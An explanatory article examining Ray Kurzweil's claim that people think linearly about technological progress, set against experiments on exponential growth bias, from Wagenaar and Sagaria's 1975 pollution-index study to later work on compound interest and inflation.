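# The claim that human intuition is linear, and the research on exponential growth bias

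## The claim that people think linearly, and the argument built on it

Many writers on the future of technology claim that human intuition is linear, meaning that people expect each coming year to bring the same amount of change as recent years. If technology improves by repeated doubling, people who think this way will greatly underestimate its progress. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form in 2001, and others have since used it to explain why people doubt forecasts of fast technological change. Since 1975, psychologists and economists have studied a related error called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition. Their experiments deal with number series, savings, debt and, from 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic.

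### What Kurzweil accuses forecasters of

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of technological progress with a "historical exponential view". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) repeats the passage almost word for word and adds that almost everyone he meets has a linear view of the future.

Kurzweil argues that people today expect technology to progress but wrongly assume that it will do so at the present pace. He thinks our ancestors expected no change and were proved right, because growth a thousand years ago was too slow for anyone to notice. He gives two reasons for the modern mistake. A short enough stretch of an exponential curve is nearly straight, and recent experience dominates memory, so even someone who has lived through an acceleration takes the latest pace for the normal one. Kurzweil (2008), in *Expect exponential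 progress*, summarized the problem by saying that people "think linearly" while progress is exponential. In an essay for MIT Technology Review (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, attributed the same mistake to people who expect AI to plateau.

Kurzweil applies this diagnosis in an anecdote about a panel on nanotechnology. A Nobel laureate on the panel had said that self-replicating devices of molecular size were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted a hundred years as an estimate of the amount of work at today's rate of progress, but argued that the rate doubles every decade, so the work will take only twenty-five calendar years.

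This reply works only if the laureate assumed a constant rate of progress. If his estimate of a hundred calendar years already allowed for better instruments and more researchers, Kurzweil has counted the acceleration twice. Kurzweil tells the story twice, and neither version makes clear whether the estimate included those improvements.

### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Cash in a drawer grows linearly if someone adds 100 dollars every month. Money in an account that pays 7 per cent a year grows exponentially, doubling about every ten years. For a growth rate of *g* per period, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) periods, and it stays the same however large the quantity becomes.

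Suppose a quantity equals 1 today and doubles every *T* years. After *t* years it equals 2^(*t*/*T*). Today's slope is (ln 2)/*T*, so a forecaster who measures today's pace exactly and extends it predicts 1 + 0.69 × *t*/*T*. This prediction is the tangent line, which touches the curve at the present moment.

| Doubling times elapsed | True multiple | Straight-line forecast | Forecast as a share of the truth |
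|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.1 | 38% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 0.8% |

The error in a linear extrapolation depends on how many times the quantity doubles, not on the number of years. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, so a straight line drawn at today's rate of growth misses its size in five years by only about half a per cent. Kurzweil reckoned that computing power per dollar was doubling every year when he wrote his essay. At that speed it grows 32-fold in five years, while the straight line predicts 4.5-fold growth.

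The error looks even worse when forecasting dates. A thousandfold increase takes ten doubling times along the exponential curve but nearly 1,500 along the straight line.

Dates also make it possible to check whether a sceptic was thinking linearly, and one of Kurzweil's favourite examples, the Human Genome Project, does badly on this check. When the project began in 1990, critics thought it could not finish in the planned fifteen years, but it did. In Kurzweil's 2001 essay, the critics conclude from the current speed of sequencing that the job will take thousands of years. In his 2005 book, they are biochemists who have just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and who expect, "even with reasonable anticipated advances", that the whole will take a century or more. Only the first version describes linear thinking. At a constant pace, one ten-thousandth a year means ten thousand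 years. To bring that down to one century, the biochemists must have expected the pace to rise enormously, for example by doubling every eleven years or so. That is close to the rate at which Kurzweil thinks technical progress in general speeds up. The biochemists in the second version were badly wrong about the doubling time, but they were not assuming a constant pace.

Even on Kurzweil's own account, linear intuition is only one of several sources of bad forecasts. The tangent to an exponential curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so a linear thinker who has today's pace right can only underestimate future progress. Yet Kurzweil also says that people overestimate what technology will do in the short term, which he attributes to their leaving out necessary details. He also describes people who discover an exponential trend and expect too much too soon, as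 investors did in the Internet bubble of 1997–2000.

Kurzweil's remedy is to plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and its steepness gives the doubling time. In the 2001 essay he plots the number of Internet hosts both ways. On the ordinary axis the number barely rises until the mid-1990s, when the Internet seems to come out of nowhere, but the logarithmic axis shows that it had been growing all along. In his figures the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s and, at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later, but the general public noticed only the second increase.

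A reader on the economics site Econlib (2005) asked, with some glee, whether a doubling every decade isn't a linear trend too. On a logarithmic axis it is. Kurzweil also lays a ruler along past data and extends the line; he differs from the linear forecaster in his choice of axis. (He would add that his data on computing bend upwards even on the logarithmic chart, because the doubling time itself shrank, from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth.)

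The logarithmic chart also shows that a pure exponential has no "knee of the curve", the term Kurzweil often uses for the point where growth supposedly turns explosive. Every stretch of the curve looks like every other stretch after a change of scale. The bend in his illustration appears where it does because the vertical axis stops at 160, and it would move to the right if the axis extended to a million. A growing technology may well start to matter to people's lives at some point, as the Internet did in the 1990s, but the mathematics doesn't determine when.

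### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking number is that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He derives it from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. This is easy to check. Let today's rate be one year of progress per calendar year. After *t* years the rate is 2^(*t*/10), and the total for the century is the area under that curve:

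∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

So the stated assumption gives about three-quarters of the stated result. Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the total and may explain the rest. He may instead have worked decade by decade, applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole of it, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same shortcut gives exactly one hundred years of progress in twenty-five years, the figure Kurzweil used against the Nobel laureate. Smooth doubling gives only 67 years of progress in that time and needs thirty years to reach a hundred. The shortcut also fits a talk that Kurzweil gave to the Long Now Foundation. According to Brand, in *Ray Kurzweil*, he promised 10,000 years of progress in the next ninety; the shortcut gives 10,220, and smooth doubling about 7,400. This explanation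 is a guess from the numbers. It makes little difference to his case, since even 15,000 years of progress in a century would be astonishing.

The bigger problem is that one can count transistors or Internet hosts, but "progress" in general has no agreed measure. Without one, it's hard to say what a year of progress is or what it would mean for the rate to double.

Kurzweil does have a stand-in for the rate of progress, which is the time an invention takes to spread to a quarter of the American population. By his dates, that time fell from 35 years for the telephone to 31 for the radio and 7 for the World Wide Web. However, he gets a doubling in roughly a decade only by using the last step, from the mobile phone to the Web. From the radio to the Web, adoption times halved about every 44 years. A rate of progress that doubles every 44 years would make the twenty-first century worth about 250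 years of progress at the 2000 rate, not 14,800. Kurzweil can answer that a long average is the wrong guide when the pace is rising, but then the growth rate for the entire century rests on a single pair of inventions. Adoption time also measures how quickly people take up a device, which need not track how much inventors have achieved.

Economists do have a defined unit, output per hour of work, and Econlib published a calculation of what would happen if its growth rate doubled every ten years. If productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and by 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. American productivity growth was far below both figures. Kurzweil could reject this test because productivity statistics miss much of what new technology does for people, but he would then need to offer another measure.

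*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputes the 20,000-year figure by working out the growth rate it implies, which is about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every decade. At that rate, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier time put together. Progress from 1992 to 2002 would therefore have to match everything humans achieved between a million BC and 1992, which is absurd on any reasonable definition of progress.

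This refutation is a bit quick, because it works only if the rate of progress has always doubled every ten years, and Kurzweil says the doubling used to be slower. He estimates that the twentieth century made 20 to 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, whereas a constant ten-year doubling would give 14. But his figures still imply that roughly a third of the century's progress fell in its last decade. The blogger Ted Shelton (2002) suggested comparing the past ten years with the ten before them, which anyone over thirty can do from memory. If Kurzweil is right, the later decade should contain about twice as much change.

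The Princeton CITP post also admits that the 20,000 years had sounded roughly plausible at first, and attributes this to how badly people think about exponentials. Kurzweil uses the same weakness to explain the opposite reaction, disbelief in exponential forecasts.

### Grains, lilies and bacteria

Teachers had parables about doubling long before Kurzweil. In the oldest, the inventor of chess asks his ruler for one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Kurzweil's version uses rice and an emperor of China. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor is only starting to take notice. The full board comes to 18 million trillion grains, which would need fields with twice the area of the Earth's surface. In 2001 Kurzweil placed computing just past the middle of the board,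 with slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable machines.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by Donella Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, describes a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days, choking it. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on the twenty-ninth day and leaves one day to act. The physicist Albert Bartlett, who gave the same lecture on growth well over a thousand times from 1969 onwards, used the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is still 97 per cent empty. Kurzweil also tells a lily story, in which the owner of a lake goes on holiday while the pads cover less than 1 per cent of it and returns seven doublings later to find the fish dead.

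These stories teach the arithmetic, but in every one the listener is told at the outset that something doubles, as the lily does each day, and only has to do the sum. Someone thinking about the future of computing or medicine isn't told this. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the quantity in question doubles, how fast, and for how long.

It's also odd that Kurzweil uses these stories, because Meadows and Bartlett told them to show that growth reaches a limit sooner than people think. The pond fills up, and the emperor can't pay because the Earth doesn't have enough land to grow the rice. Kurzweil draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic, that growth will continue much further than sceptics expect. The arithmetic is equally compatible with both conclusions, so choosing between them requires something else.

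### The argument in four premises

Kurzweil never sets his case against the sceptics out step by step. Written out, it needs something like the following:

1. People underestimate exponential growth.
2. Those who doubt fast technological change are making that error.
3. The quantity in question grows exponentially and will go on doing so over the forecast period.
4. Growth in that quantity brings the predicted outcome.

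Conclusion: the sceptics' forecasts are too slow.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on premises 3 and 4. If computing power keeps doubling, and enough of it will produce machines as capable as people by a certain date, then anyone who predicts a much later date is wrong, however they reached it. Premises 1 and 2 would explain the sceptics' mistake, but they can't show on their own that the sceptics are mistaken, because a person can reason badly and still arrive at the right date.

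Kurzweil treats the link from quantity to outcome (premise 4) with some care. He writes in the 2001 essay that hardware with the capacity of the brain is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and he makes a separate argument about the software. The distinction matters for his best-known date, 2045, when he expects the "singularity", his name for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a short analysis of the 2005 book, reconstructs how he arrives at that date. The date appears to rest largely on an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess at how much computation it takes to disrupt human society. Readers can check the extrapolation against data each year, but they can't check the guess this way, and a better understanding of exponential growth would not improve it.

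To support premise 3, that growth will continue, a forecaster needs a record of past growth and a reason to think it will last. Kurzweil plots 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and argues that whenever one technology levels off, as vacuum tubes did, another takes over, so that "we can confidently predict its continuation". He may be right, but this is a claim about engineering and economics, and someone who rejects it may still understand doubling.

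Proponents are most inclined to take premise 2 for granted. Establishing it would require looking at what particular sceptics wrote and how they reached their dates. A critic who expects chips to run into a physical barrier is disputing premise 3, and one who thinks faster chips won't add up to understanding is disputing premise 4. Either could have calculated the exponential growth correctly. Kurzweil even offers an explanation for the experts among the sceptics that doesn't involve faulty extrapolation. He calls it "scientist's pessimism", and says they are so deep in the difficulties of their current work, and so well trained in caution, that they fail to see where their field is heading.

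Psychologists can directly test only premise 1. They can give people a series of numbers or an interest rate, ask them to estimate a later value, and compare the answers with the correct one. If most people underestimate it, a given sceptic is somewhat more likely to have underestimated growth too, though this can't replace examining the sceptic's actual reasons. Such experiments have no bearing on premises 3 and 4, because the experimenter, like the teller of the lily story, decides in advance how the quantity grows.

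## The first experiments, 1975 to 1979, and the flaws in the most cited one

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar, a Dutch psychologist then working in Pennsylvania, and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known test of whether people underestimate exponential growth, in *Misperception of exponential growth*. They told participants that an index of pollution in the upper air had stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years after the last figure.

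The numbers are the first five powers of the constant e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers. The index therefore grows by about 172 per cent a year and doubles roughly every eight months. If it continues at that rate, it reaches e¹⁰, or about 22,026, in the year the question asks about. The experimenters counted this figure, the normative value, as the correct answer.

The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. For the pollution index, half the correct answer is about 11,000 and a tenth is about 2,200.

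Anyone who extended the series in a straight line would have been in the lowest group, because the index rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 five more times gives 613. But other ways of extending the series also give low answers.

| What happens each year after 148 | Prediction five years on | Share of 22,026 | Years until the index reaches 22,026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 93 | 613 | 3% | 235 |
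| Add 50 per cent | 1,124 | 5% | 12.3 |
| Double | 4,736 | 22% | 7.2 |
| Multiply by 7/3, the ratio of the first two numbers | 10,236 | 46% | 5.9 |
| Multiply by 148/55, the ratio of the last two | 20,881 | 95% | 5.1 |

Multiplying by 7/3 every year is sound exponential reasoning, but it gives less than half the normative value, because rounding distorted the first ratio and a small error in the yearly factor compounds. The 90 per cent could therefore include people who understood quite well that the growth was exponential. The two-thirds figure is more robust. To give an estimate below a tenth of the normative value, a person must expect the index to multiply by less than 1.72 a year, and the lowest ratio between neighbouring numbers in the series is 2.33.

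Kurzweil and the sceptics argue mostly about dates, and how far off a predicted date is depends heavily on the kind of mistake people make. Someone who expects growth of 50 per cent a year predicts only a twentieth of the right value, but expects the index to reach 22,026 in about twelve years instead of five. Someone who extrapolates in a straight line would expect it to take 235 years. The share of answers below a half or a tenth of the right value doesn't show which of these mistakes people were making.

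### Misreading the growth rate

Wagenaar and Sagaria also presented exponential series as graphs, and people did even worse with those. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar summarize the earlier results with a formula in which people multiply by a constant factor that is too small. By that formula, most people perceived about a fifth of the true growth rate from a table of numbers and only about a twenty-fifth from a graph.

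The participants who did better in 1975 weren't much more sensitive to the growth rate than the others. They were mainly more willing to give large numbers, and experience with the task helped in the same way. This means a person can get closer to the right answer just by giving larger estimates.

In one of Wagenaar and Sagaria's conditions, participants filled in the series year by year instead of jumping straight to the final value. This made no difference to how much of the growth rate they perceived, and they applied the same low multiplier at each step. The result suggests that people misjudge the growth itself, rather than seeing it correctly and then multiplying badly. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people apply the right kind of rule with the wrong numbers, because they misjudged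 the growth when they looked at the data.

Most of the difficulty in the 1975 task, then, was working out the growth rate, which is given in the parables about chessboards and lilies.

### Turning the series upside down

Wagenaar looked for a way to present exponential growth that ordinary people could follow, and one idea was to show a quantity that shrinks as the original one grows. Crime can be shown as the time between two crimes, rising prices as the amount of petrol a dollar buys, and population growth as the land available per person. The idea came from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people made much better guesses at the product 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 than at 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8. The two are equal, but the first begins with large products, which suggest a large answer.

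In reverse, the pollution index falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 in successive years, and five years later it is 3. Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers will find this much easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026, although the yearly ratio is the same.

They gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 falling series, with thirty seconds for each, and told them to use intuition rather than formal mathematics. One group predicted the value in 1980, five years after the last number. The best quarter of this group gave answers in line with the correct values. The median student accounted for 54 to 65 per cent of the rate of decline, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The weakest quarter did no better than people had done with rising series.

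For the series that fell from about 25,000 to 683, the median student would, by the formula fitted to the answers, predict about 24 for 1980, three times the normative value of about 8. That error is considerable, but most participants in 1975 had missed by a factor of more than ten.

The other group had to say when the series would reach a stated level, and the right answer was always 1980. Three-quarters of these students named 1982 or an earlier year. Technology forecasts are often given as dates, so it's a pity that nobody in this experiment estimated dates from a rising series as well.

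A straight line can't account for the students' mistakes with falling numbers. The last drop in the backwards pollution index is 694, so a straight line from 403 goes below zero within a year. Anyone extending that line would have expected the series to fall much too fast, but in general the students expected it to fall too slowly.

Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to where the correct answer lies. In a rising series, it is far above every number shown, and people can get near it only by guessing wildly high. In a falling series, most of the decline has already happened in the numbers shown, and the answer can't be below zero. They compare the rising task to a strength test with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which can't distinguish strong people from weak ones because nobody can lift it.

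For graphs they needed a different method, because the end of a falling exponential curve lies so close to the axis that even a very wrong answer looks nearly right. They showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one curve heading for the top margin and one heading for the bottom, and asked which curve would reach its margin first. The two always arrived at the same time, but one started flat and steepened while the other started steep and flattened out. In 67 per cent of the comparisons the students chose the curve that started steep. This preference was strong when the curves bent sharply and disappeared when they bent only gently. The experimenters concede that people who extended the visible part of each curve in a straight line would have made the same choices in this experiment.

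Much of the data in arguments about technology could be inverted in the same way. Kurzweil plots computing power per dollar, but he could instead quote the price of a fixed amount of computation, which halves whenever computing power per dollar doubles. The evidence from Utrecht suggests that his readers would then judge the trend more accurately, though most would probably still expect too little change.

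### More data, worse forecasts

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people would see the pattern if they had more than five numbers. Their subjects were 128 psychology students at Leiden. All of them saw the same growth, from 3 to 148, but some saw it in three numbers (3, 20, 148), some in five, and some in seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The students had twenty seconds to predict the number after the same length of time had passed again.

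The students with three numbers gave higher, and so better, answers than those with seven. Among students who heard that the numbers covered five years, the difference was about threefold. The following answers, for the slowest and fastest growth in the experiment, come from the lines that the experimenters fitted to all the groups together.

| Series shown | Normative value | Answer from 3 numbers | From 5 numbers | From 7 numbers |
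|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 148 | 8,103 | 780 | 440 | 320 |
| 5 to 2,981 | 1.8 million | 12,600 | 10,400 | 6,900 |

The best of these answers is a tenth of the normative value. More strikingly, the students responded little to the speed of growth. They should have multiplied the last number by 55 for the slower series and by about 600 for the faster one. When shown seven numbers, they multiplied it by a little over two in both cases, and when shown three, by four or five. Seeing fewer numbers led the students to multiply by more, but did not help them distinguish fast growth from very fast growth.

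The experimenters had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as the numbers get closer together. The explanation resembles Kurzweil's point that a short enough stretch of an exponential curve is nearly straight. If it applies outside the experiment, somebody who follows a technology month by month should expect less growth from it than somebody who checks every few years. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because the Leiden students had twenty seconds and a list of bare numbers, while a person who follows a technology knows many other things about it.

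The same two psychologists published *The pond-and-duckweed problem* in 1979, reporting three experiments that presented growth without numbers. As with numbers, people did worse when they saw the growth at more points. They seemed to rely on only three or four of the samples they saw. The duckweed problem is much like the water lily one in *The Limits to Growth*, except that participants had to judge for themselves how fast the plant was spreading.

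### Hamann's critique

Researchers still cite the 1975 study, and increasingly often. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, a review of the study in the journal *PNAS*, Hamann (2022) calls it "seriously flawed" and criticizes scholars for repeating its errors for decades when they should have caught them early.

Hamann takes the case as a reminder of how readily even experienced and well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential growth, not as evidence that people are good at judging it. His title refers to how the researchers unintentionally demonstrated their study's claim by misjudging exponential growth themselves.

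The two researchers' slip is ironic, but it is weak evidence. It shows that expertise doesn't protect everyone, but not how many people underestimate growth or by how much, which the experiment was supposed to measure. If the study is as flawed as Hamann thinks, writers should stop quoting the 90 per cent and the two-thirds as measurements of the public.

These flaws could also affect the follow-ups, which came from Wagenaar's own circle and used the same kind of series, the same formula, and the same idea of a correct answer. The claim that falling numbers reduce the error relies on the study that Hamann criticizes. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their Utrecht students only falling series in the numerical experiment, and compared the results with those for the rising series of 1975, which other people had answered in a separate experiment. The difference is so large that it's unlikely to be due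 to chance, but the comparison is weaker than one between two groups in the same experiment.

Other results from the 1970s are more reliable. In the experiment with two curves on each graph, every student judged both kinds of curve. In the Leiden experiment, the groups given three, five and seven numbers answered questions about the same underlying series at around the same time. The students given three numbers gave higher answers than those given seven, and this difference does not depend on the normative value. Even without the 1975 study, these experiments show that the way growth is presented changes what people expect from it.

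### Evidence from other designs

Later researchers, using quite different methods, have also found that people underestimate exponential growth, so the general finding no longer depends on the pollution index. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They also varied the amount of random scatter, the scale of the vertical axis, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy.

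People might give low answers about a pollution index because they are generally reluctant to go far beyond the last number on the page. They would then also fall short when extending a rising straight line, but Ciccione and colleagues found that people hardly did. So the problem seems related to exponential growth in particular.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, removed the number series. They told people how fast a quantity was growing and asked where it would end up, much as in the lily story. They counted a person's beliefs as accurate if they matched the true function at every point in time. People made much smaller errors when the speed was given as a doubling time than when it was given as a growth rate. This complicates the 1975 conclusion that people go wrong mainly in reading the data, because these participants were told the speed of growth and their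 errors still depended on how it was worded.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found the same kind of underestimation using real COVID-19 case numbers instead of an invented index.

Long before Hamann wrote, psychologists had stopped arguing about whether the effect exists. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) and *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (Keren, 1984) disagree about the mental process that produces the error.

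### Who decides that the growth continues

All these tasks have a correct answer because the experimenter chose an exponential function and assumed it would continue. The five numbers in the pollution index also fit other curves. The simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of *x*) that passes through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 4,353 in the year for which Wagenaar and Sagaria's correct answer was 22,026. A logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off, can also produce these five whole numbers. With a ceiling of 10,000, it reaches about 6,900 in that year. A participant who gave either figure would be counted among the 90 per cent.

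The experimenters knew that they had to tell students to assume the trend would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for a prediction "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Wagenaar and Timmers asked what would happen "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". A student who gives a lower answer because governments would surely act against the pollution is therefore answering a different question. Such doubts are also unlikely to explain the whole result, because the Leiden students had this instruction and their typical answers were still a tenth of the normative value or less.

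Schonger and Sele note that most, perhaps all, real processes described as exponential have a limited capacity to grow, so a logistic model may suit the long run better. Someone forecasting computing power can't assume uninhibited growth, as a student in the Leiden experiment could, and may sensibly predict a lower number than the exponential curve gives.

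## Whether the intuition is linear or only too flat

A person can badly underestimate exponential growth without assuming that it is linear. Suppose three people hear that 1,000 euros will grow by 10 per cent a year, and guess how much there will be after thirty years. Anna adds the first year's interest of 100 euros thirty times. Ben realizes that the sum compounds but pictures growth of 6 per cent a year. Clara counts the interest on the original sum and the interest on that interest, but nothing further, so her estimates follow a quadratic curve (one built from *t* and *t*², where *t* is the number of years). All three guess too low, but they would give very different answers if asked when the sum will reach a million euros.

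| Reasoning | Sum after 30 years | Years until it reaches 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 17,449 | 72 |
| Ben: compounding at 6 per cent | 5,743 | 119 |
| Clara: interest on interest, but no further | 8,350 | 438 |
| Anna: the same 100 euros every year | 4,000 | 9,990 |

Kurzweil accuses sceptics of reasoning like Anna. An experiment that records only how many answers were too low can't distinguish her from Ben or Clara, so his claim needs evidence about the shape of the mistake as well as its direction.

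### Formulas for the mistaken curve

Researchers have tried to describe the mistake with formulas that predict people's answers. Schonger and Sele call these "as-if" models, because a formula can predict the answers correctly even if nobody does that calculation in their head. In what follows, a quantity starts at *S* and grows by a proportion *r* each period, so its true value after *t* periods is *S*(1 + *r*)^*t*.

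Wagenaar and Sagaria assumed that people see an exponential curve but shrink the exponent, as Ben does. In Schonger and Sele's notation, with *a* for the multiplier, people believe that the quantity will be

*a* × *S*(1 + *r*)^(β*t*), with *a* at least 1 and β between 0 and 1.

Someone with β = 0.5 expects a quantity to grow as much in thirty years as it really grows in fifteen. The multiplier *a* stands for a general tendency to give large numbers. The economists Stango and Zinman set *a* = 1, so β alone describes the error.

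The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, start from Anna's mistake instead. They imagine that only a share α of the interest goes on earning interest, while the rest piles up without growing. For a constant growth rate, the person then believes that the quantity will be

*S* × [(1 + α*r*)^*t* + (1 − α)*rt*].

With α = 1 this formula is correct, and with α = 0 it gives simple interest, a straight line. Schonger and Sele describe the same model as a weighted average of the exponential curve and the straight line, α*S*(1 + *r*)^*t* + (1 − α)*S*(1 + *rt*). The two versions agree at α = 0 and α = 1 but differ greatly in between, so a value of α means little unless the reader knows which formula it belongs to.

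### Evidence that some people add percentages

Levy and Tasoff tested their formula on 569 people from a representative panel of American households. They asked, for instance, how much 100 dollars would be worth after growing by 10 per cent in each of twenty periods. The right answer is 673 dollars, and simple interest gives 300. Participants earned money for accuracy, had a week to answer, and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

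The economists estimated that about a third of these people had an α of zero, meaning that they ignored compounding altogether. The median was 0.6, and 96 per cent were below 1. This is probably the best evidence that many people think linearly, though it also shows that most people take at least some account of compounding.

Some of the answers don't fit a shrunken exponent. People who shrank the growth rate would be wrong after a single period, before any interest had compounded, but three-quarters of the participants got such questions exactly right. Levy and Tasoff also used interest rates that changed from period to period. An asset that grows by 60 per cent in one period and not at all in the next grows by about 26.5 per cent per period on average, because 1.265 × 1.265 is about 1.6. Averaging the two percentages gives 30. Participants leaned towards the higher figure, as one would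 expect if they were adding percentages instead of multiplying growth factors.

*Hidden Skewness*, a working paper about growth with random gains and losses, reports a similar confusion. Most participants in its experiments expected far too narrow a range of outcomes, and their answers were consistent with mistaking repeated multiplication for addition.

Levy and Tasoff find that people expect a depreciating asset to lose value faster than it does. Students in Utrecht who looked at falling series generally made the opposite error and expected the numbers to fall too slowly. Linear extrapolation predicts the error that Levy and Tasoff found. An asset that loses 10 per cent a year for five years keeps 59 per cent of its value, but someone who subtracts 10 per cent of the original value each year expects it to keep 50 per cent.

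The most likely reason for the difference is that the Americans knew the rate of decline, so they had percentages they could be tempted to add, whereas the Utrecht students had to work out the rate from a list of numbers. If so, the kind of mistake people make depends on how the question presents the growth, and no single curve describes intuition in general.

### Jones, Keren and the quadratic curve

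Psychologists had argued about the shape of the mistake since the 1970s. In 1977 the British psychologist Gregory Jones proposed that people fit the simplest polynomial that matches the numbers they see, which is in effect what Clara does. In 1983 Gideon Keren published data on inflation, which he analysed with Wagenaar's shrunken exponent, and the dispute came to centre on these data.

In one condition, Keren gave Canadian participants the price of an object in four successive years: 0.61, 1.04, 1.76 and 3.00 dollars. He also told them that inflation had been 70 per cent a year, and asked for the price thirteen years later at the same rate. The correct answer is about 2,971 dollars, but the median answer was 20.70 dollars.

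Keren's fitted formula reproduces this median if people start from 5.73 dollars instead of 3 and let the price grow for 2.43 years instead of thirteen. Jones found it hard to believe that participants would put the wrong values into the right equation when they had been given the correct price, rate and number of years. He thought it far more likely that they weren't using the exponential equation at all. A quadratic curve fitted to the four prices gives 55.40 dollars, which is much closer to the median than 2,971.

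Jones's objection to the exponential formula is good, but the quadratic is not an especially good replacement here. Continuing the last yearly increase of 1.24 dollars in a straight line gives 19.12, which is closer to the median answer than the quadratic is. Simple interest of 70 per cent a year on 3 dollars gives 30.30, so the median participant expected even less growth than someone who ignores compounding. Levy and Tasoff's formula can't produce an answer that low with any α between 0 and 1, but a formula with a shrunken exponent can, with β at about 0.28 and no multiplier.

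Keren also tested people in Israel, where inflation had recently been very high, and found that they underestimated the growth less than the Canadians did. Jones argued that these results gave his model a clear advantage. The Canadians' answers fell below the quadratic curve and the Israelis' above it, as he would expect if people start with a quadratic and learn from experience that prices can rise faster.

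Keren replied that this crossing point was arbitrary, because moving the line of comparison down slightly on Jones's charts makes the answers cross the exponential prediction in exactly the same way. He also rejected the claim that the polynomial model was simpler because it needed only one adjustable number, saying that the quadratic Jones had fitted to his data needed three. But he wrote that the existing data were not enough to choose between the exponential and polynomial models, and that further experiments of a different kind would be needed.

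An earlier experiment had produced evidence against the polynomial explanation. If people draw the simplest polynomial through every number they see, more numbers should lead to higher answers, because higher powers grow faster. For the series from 3 to 148, Wagenaar and Timmers calculated that Jones's original rule predicts 737 from three numbers, 2,625 from five and 4,035 from seven. Their students' answers instead fell from about 780 with three numbers to 320 with seven.

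By 1984 Jones was using the quadratic for all series of this kind, however many numbers they contained, which avoided predicting higher answers. But a quadratic fitted to the Leiden series gives nearly the same answer for three, five and seven numbers (737, 735 and 722). Neither version of the polynomial rule explains why the students' answers fell by more than half.

Although the Canadian and Israeli groups surely differed in more than their experience of growth, comparing them suggests that people who have lived through fast growth learn to expect more of it. If so, intuition is too flat at least partly out of habit, and people who have spent their working lives with a rapidly improving technology may underestimate growth less.

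### A direct comparison of four curves

Benzion, Shachmurove and Yagil (2003), in *How good is the Exponential Function Discounting Formula?*, compared several curves against the same set of answers. The answers came from 163 economics students in Pennsylvania who knew the compound-interest formula but could not use calculators. The students estimated the prices of five goods at times from five years in the past to twenty years in the future. Prices rose by 3 to 50 per cent a year, depending on the good.

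The economists built their curves by writing out compound growth as a sum:

(1 + *r*)^*t* = 1 + *tr* + [*t*(*t* − 1)/2]*r*² + [*t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)/6]*r*³ + …

The first two terms give simple interest. The term with *r*² adds the interest on that interest, the term with *r*³ adds interest on that in turn, and so on. Stopping at *r*² gives Clara's quadratic, and stopping at *r*³ gives a cubic.

The students' answers generally fell between the straight line and the exponential curve. When asked about a good that cost 90 dollars and rose by 3 per cent a year, they put its price after twenty years at 149 dollars on average. Simple interest gives 144 dollars and compound interest gives 163. Across all the questions, answers averaged 79 per cent of the exponential price, about 90 per cent of the quadratic price and 136 per cent of the straight-line price. Benzion and his colleagues concluded that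 the quadratic described the students' answers best. They suggest that people begin with simple interest and then add something for compounding, but not enough.

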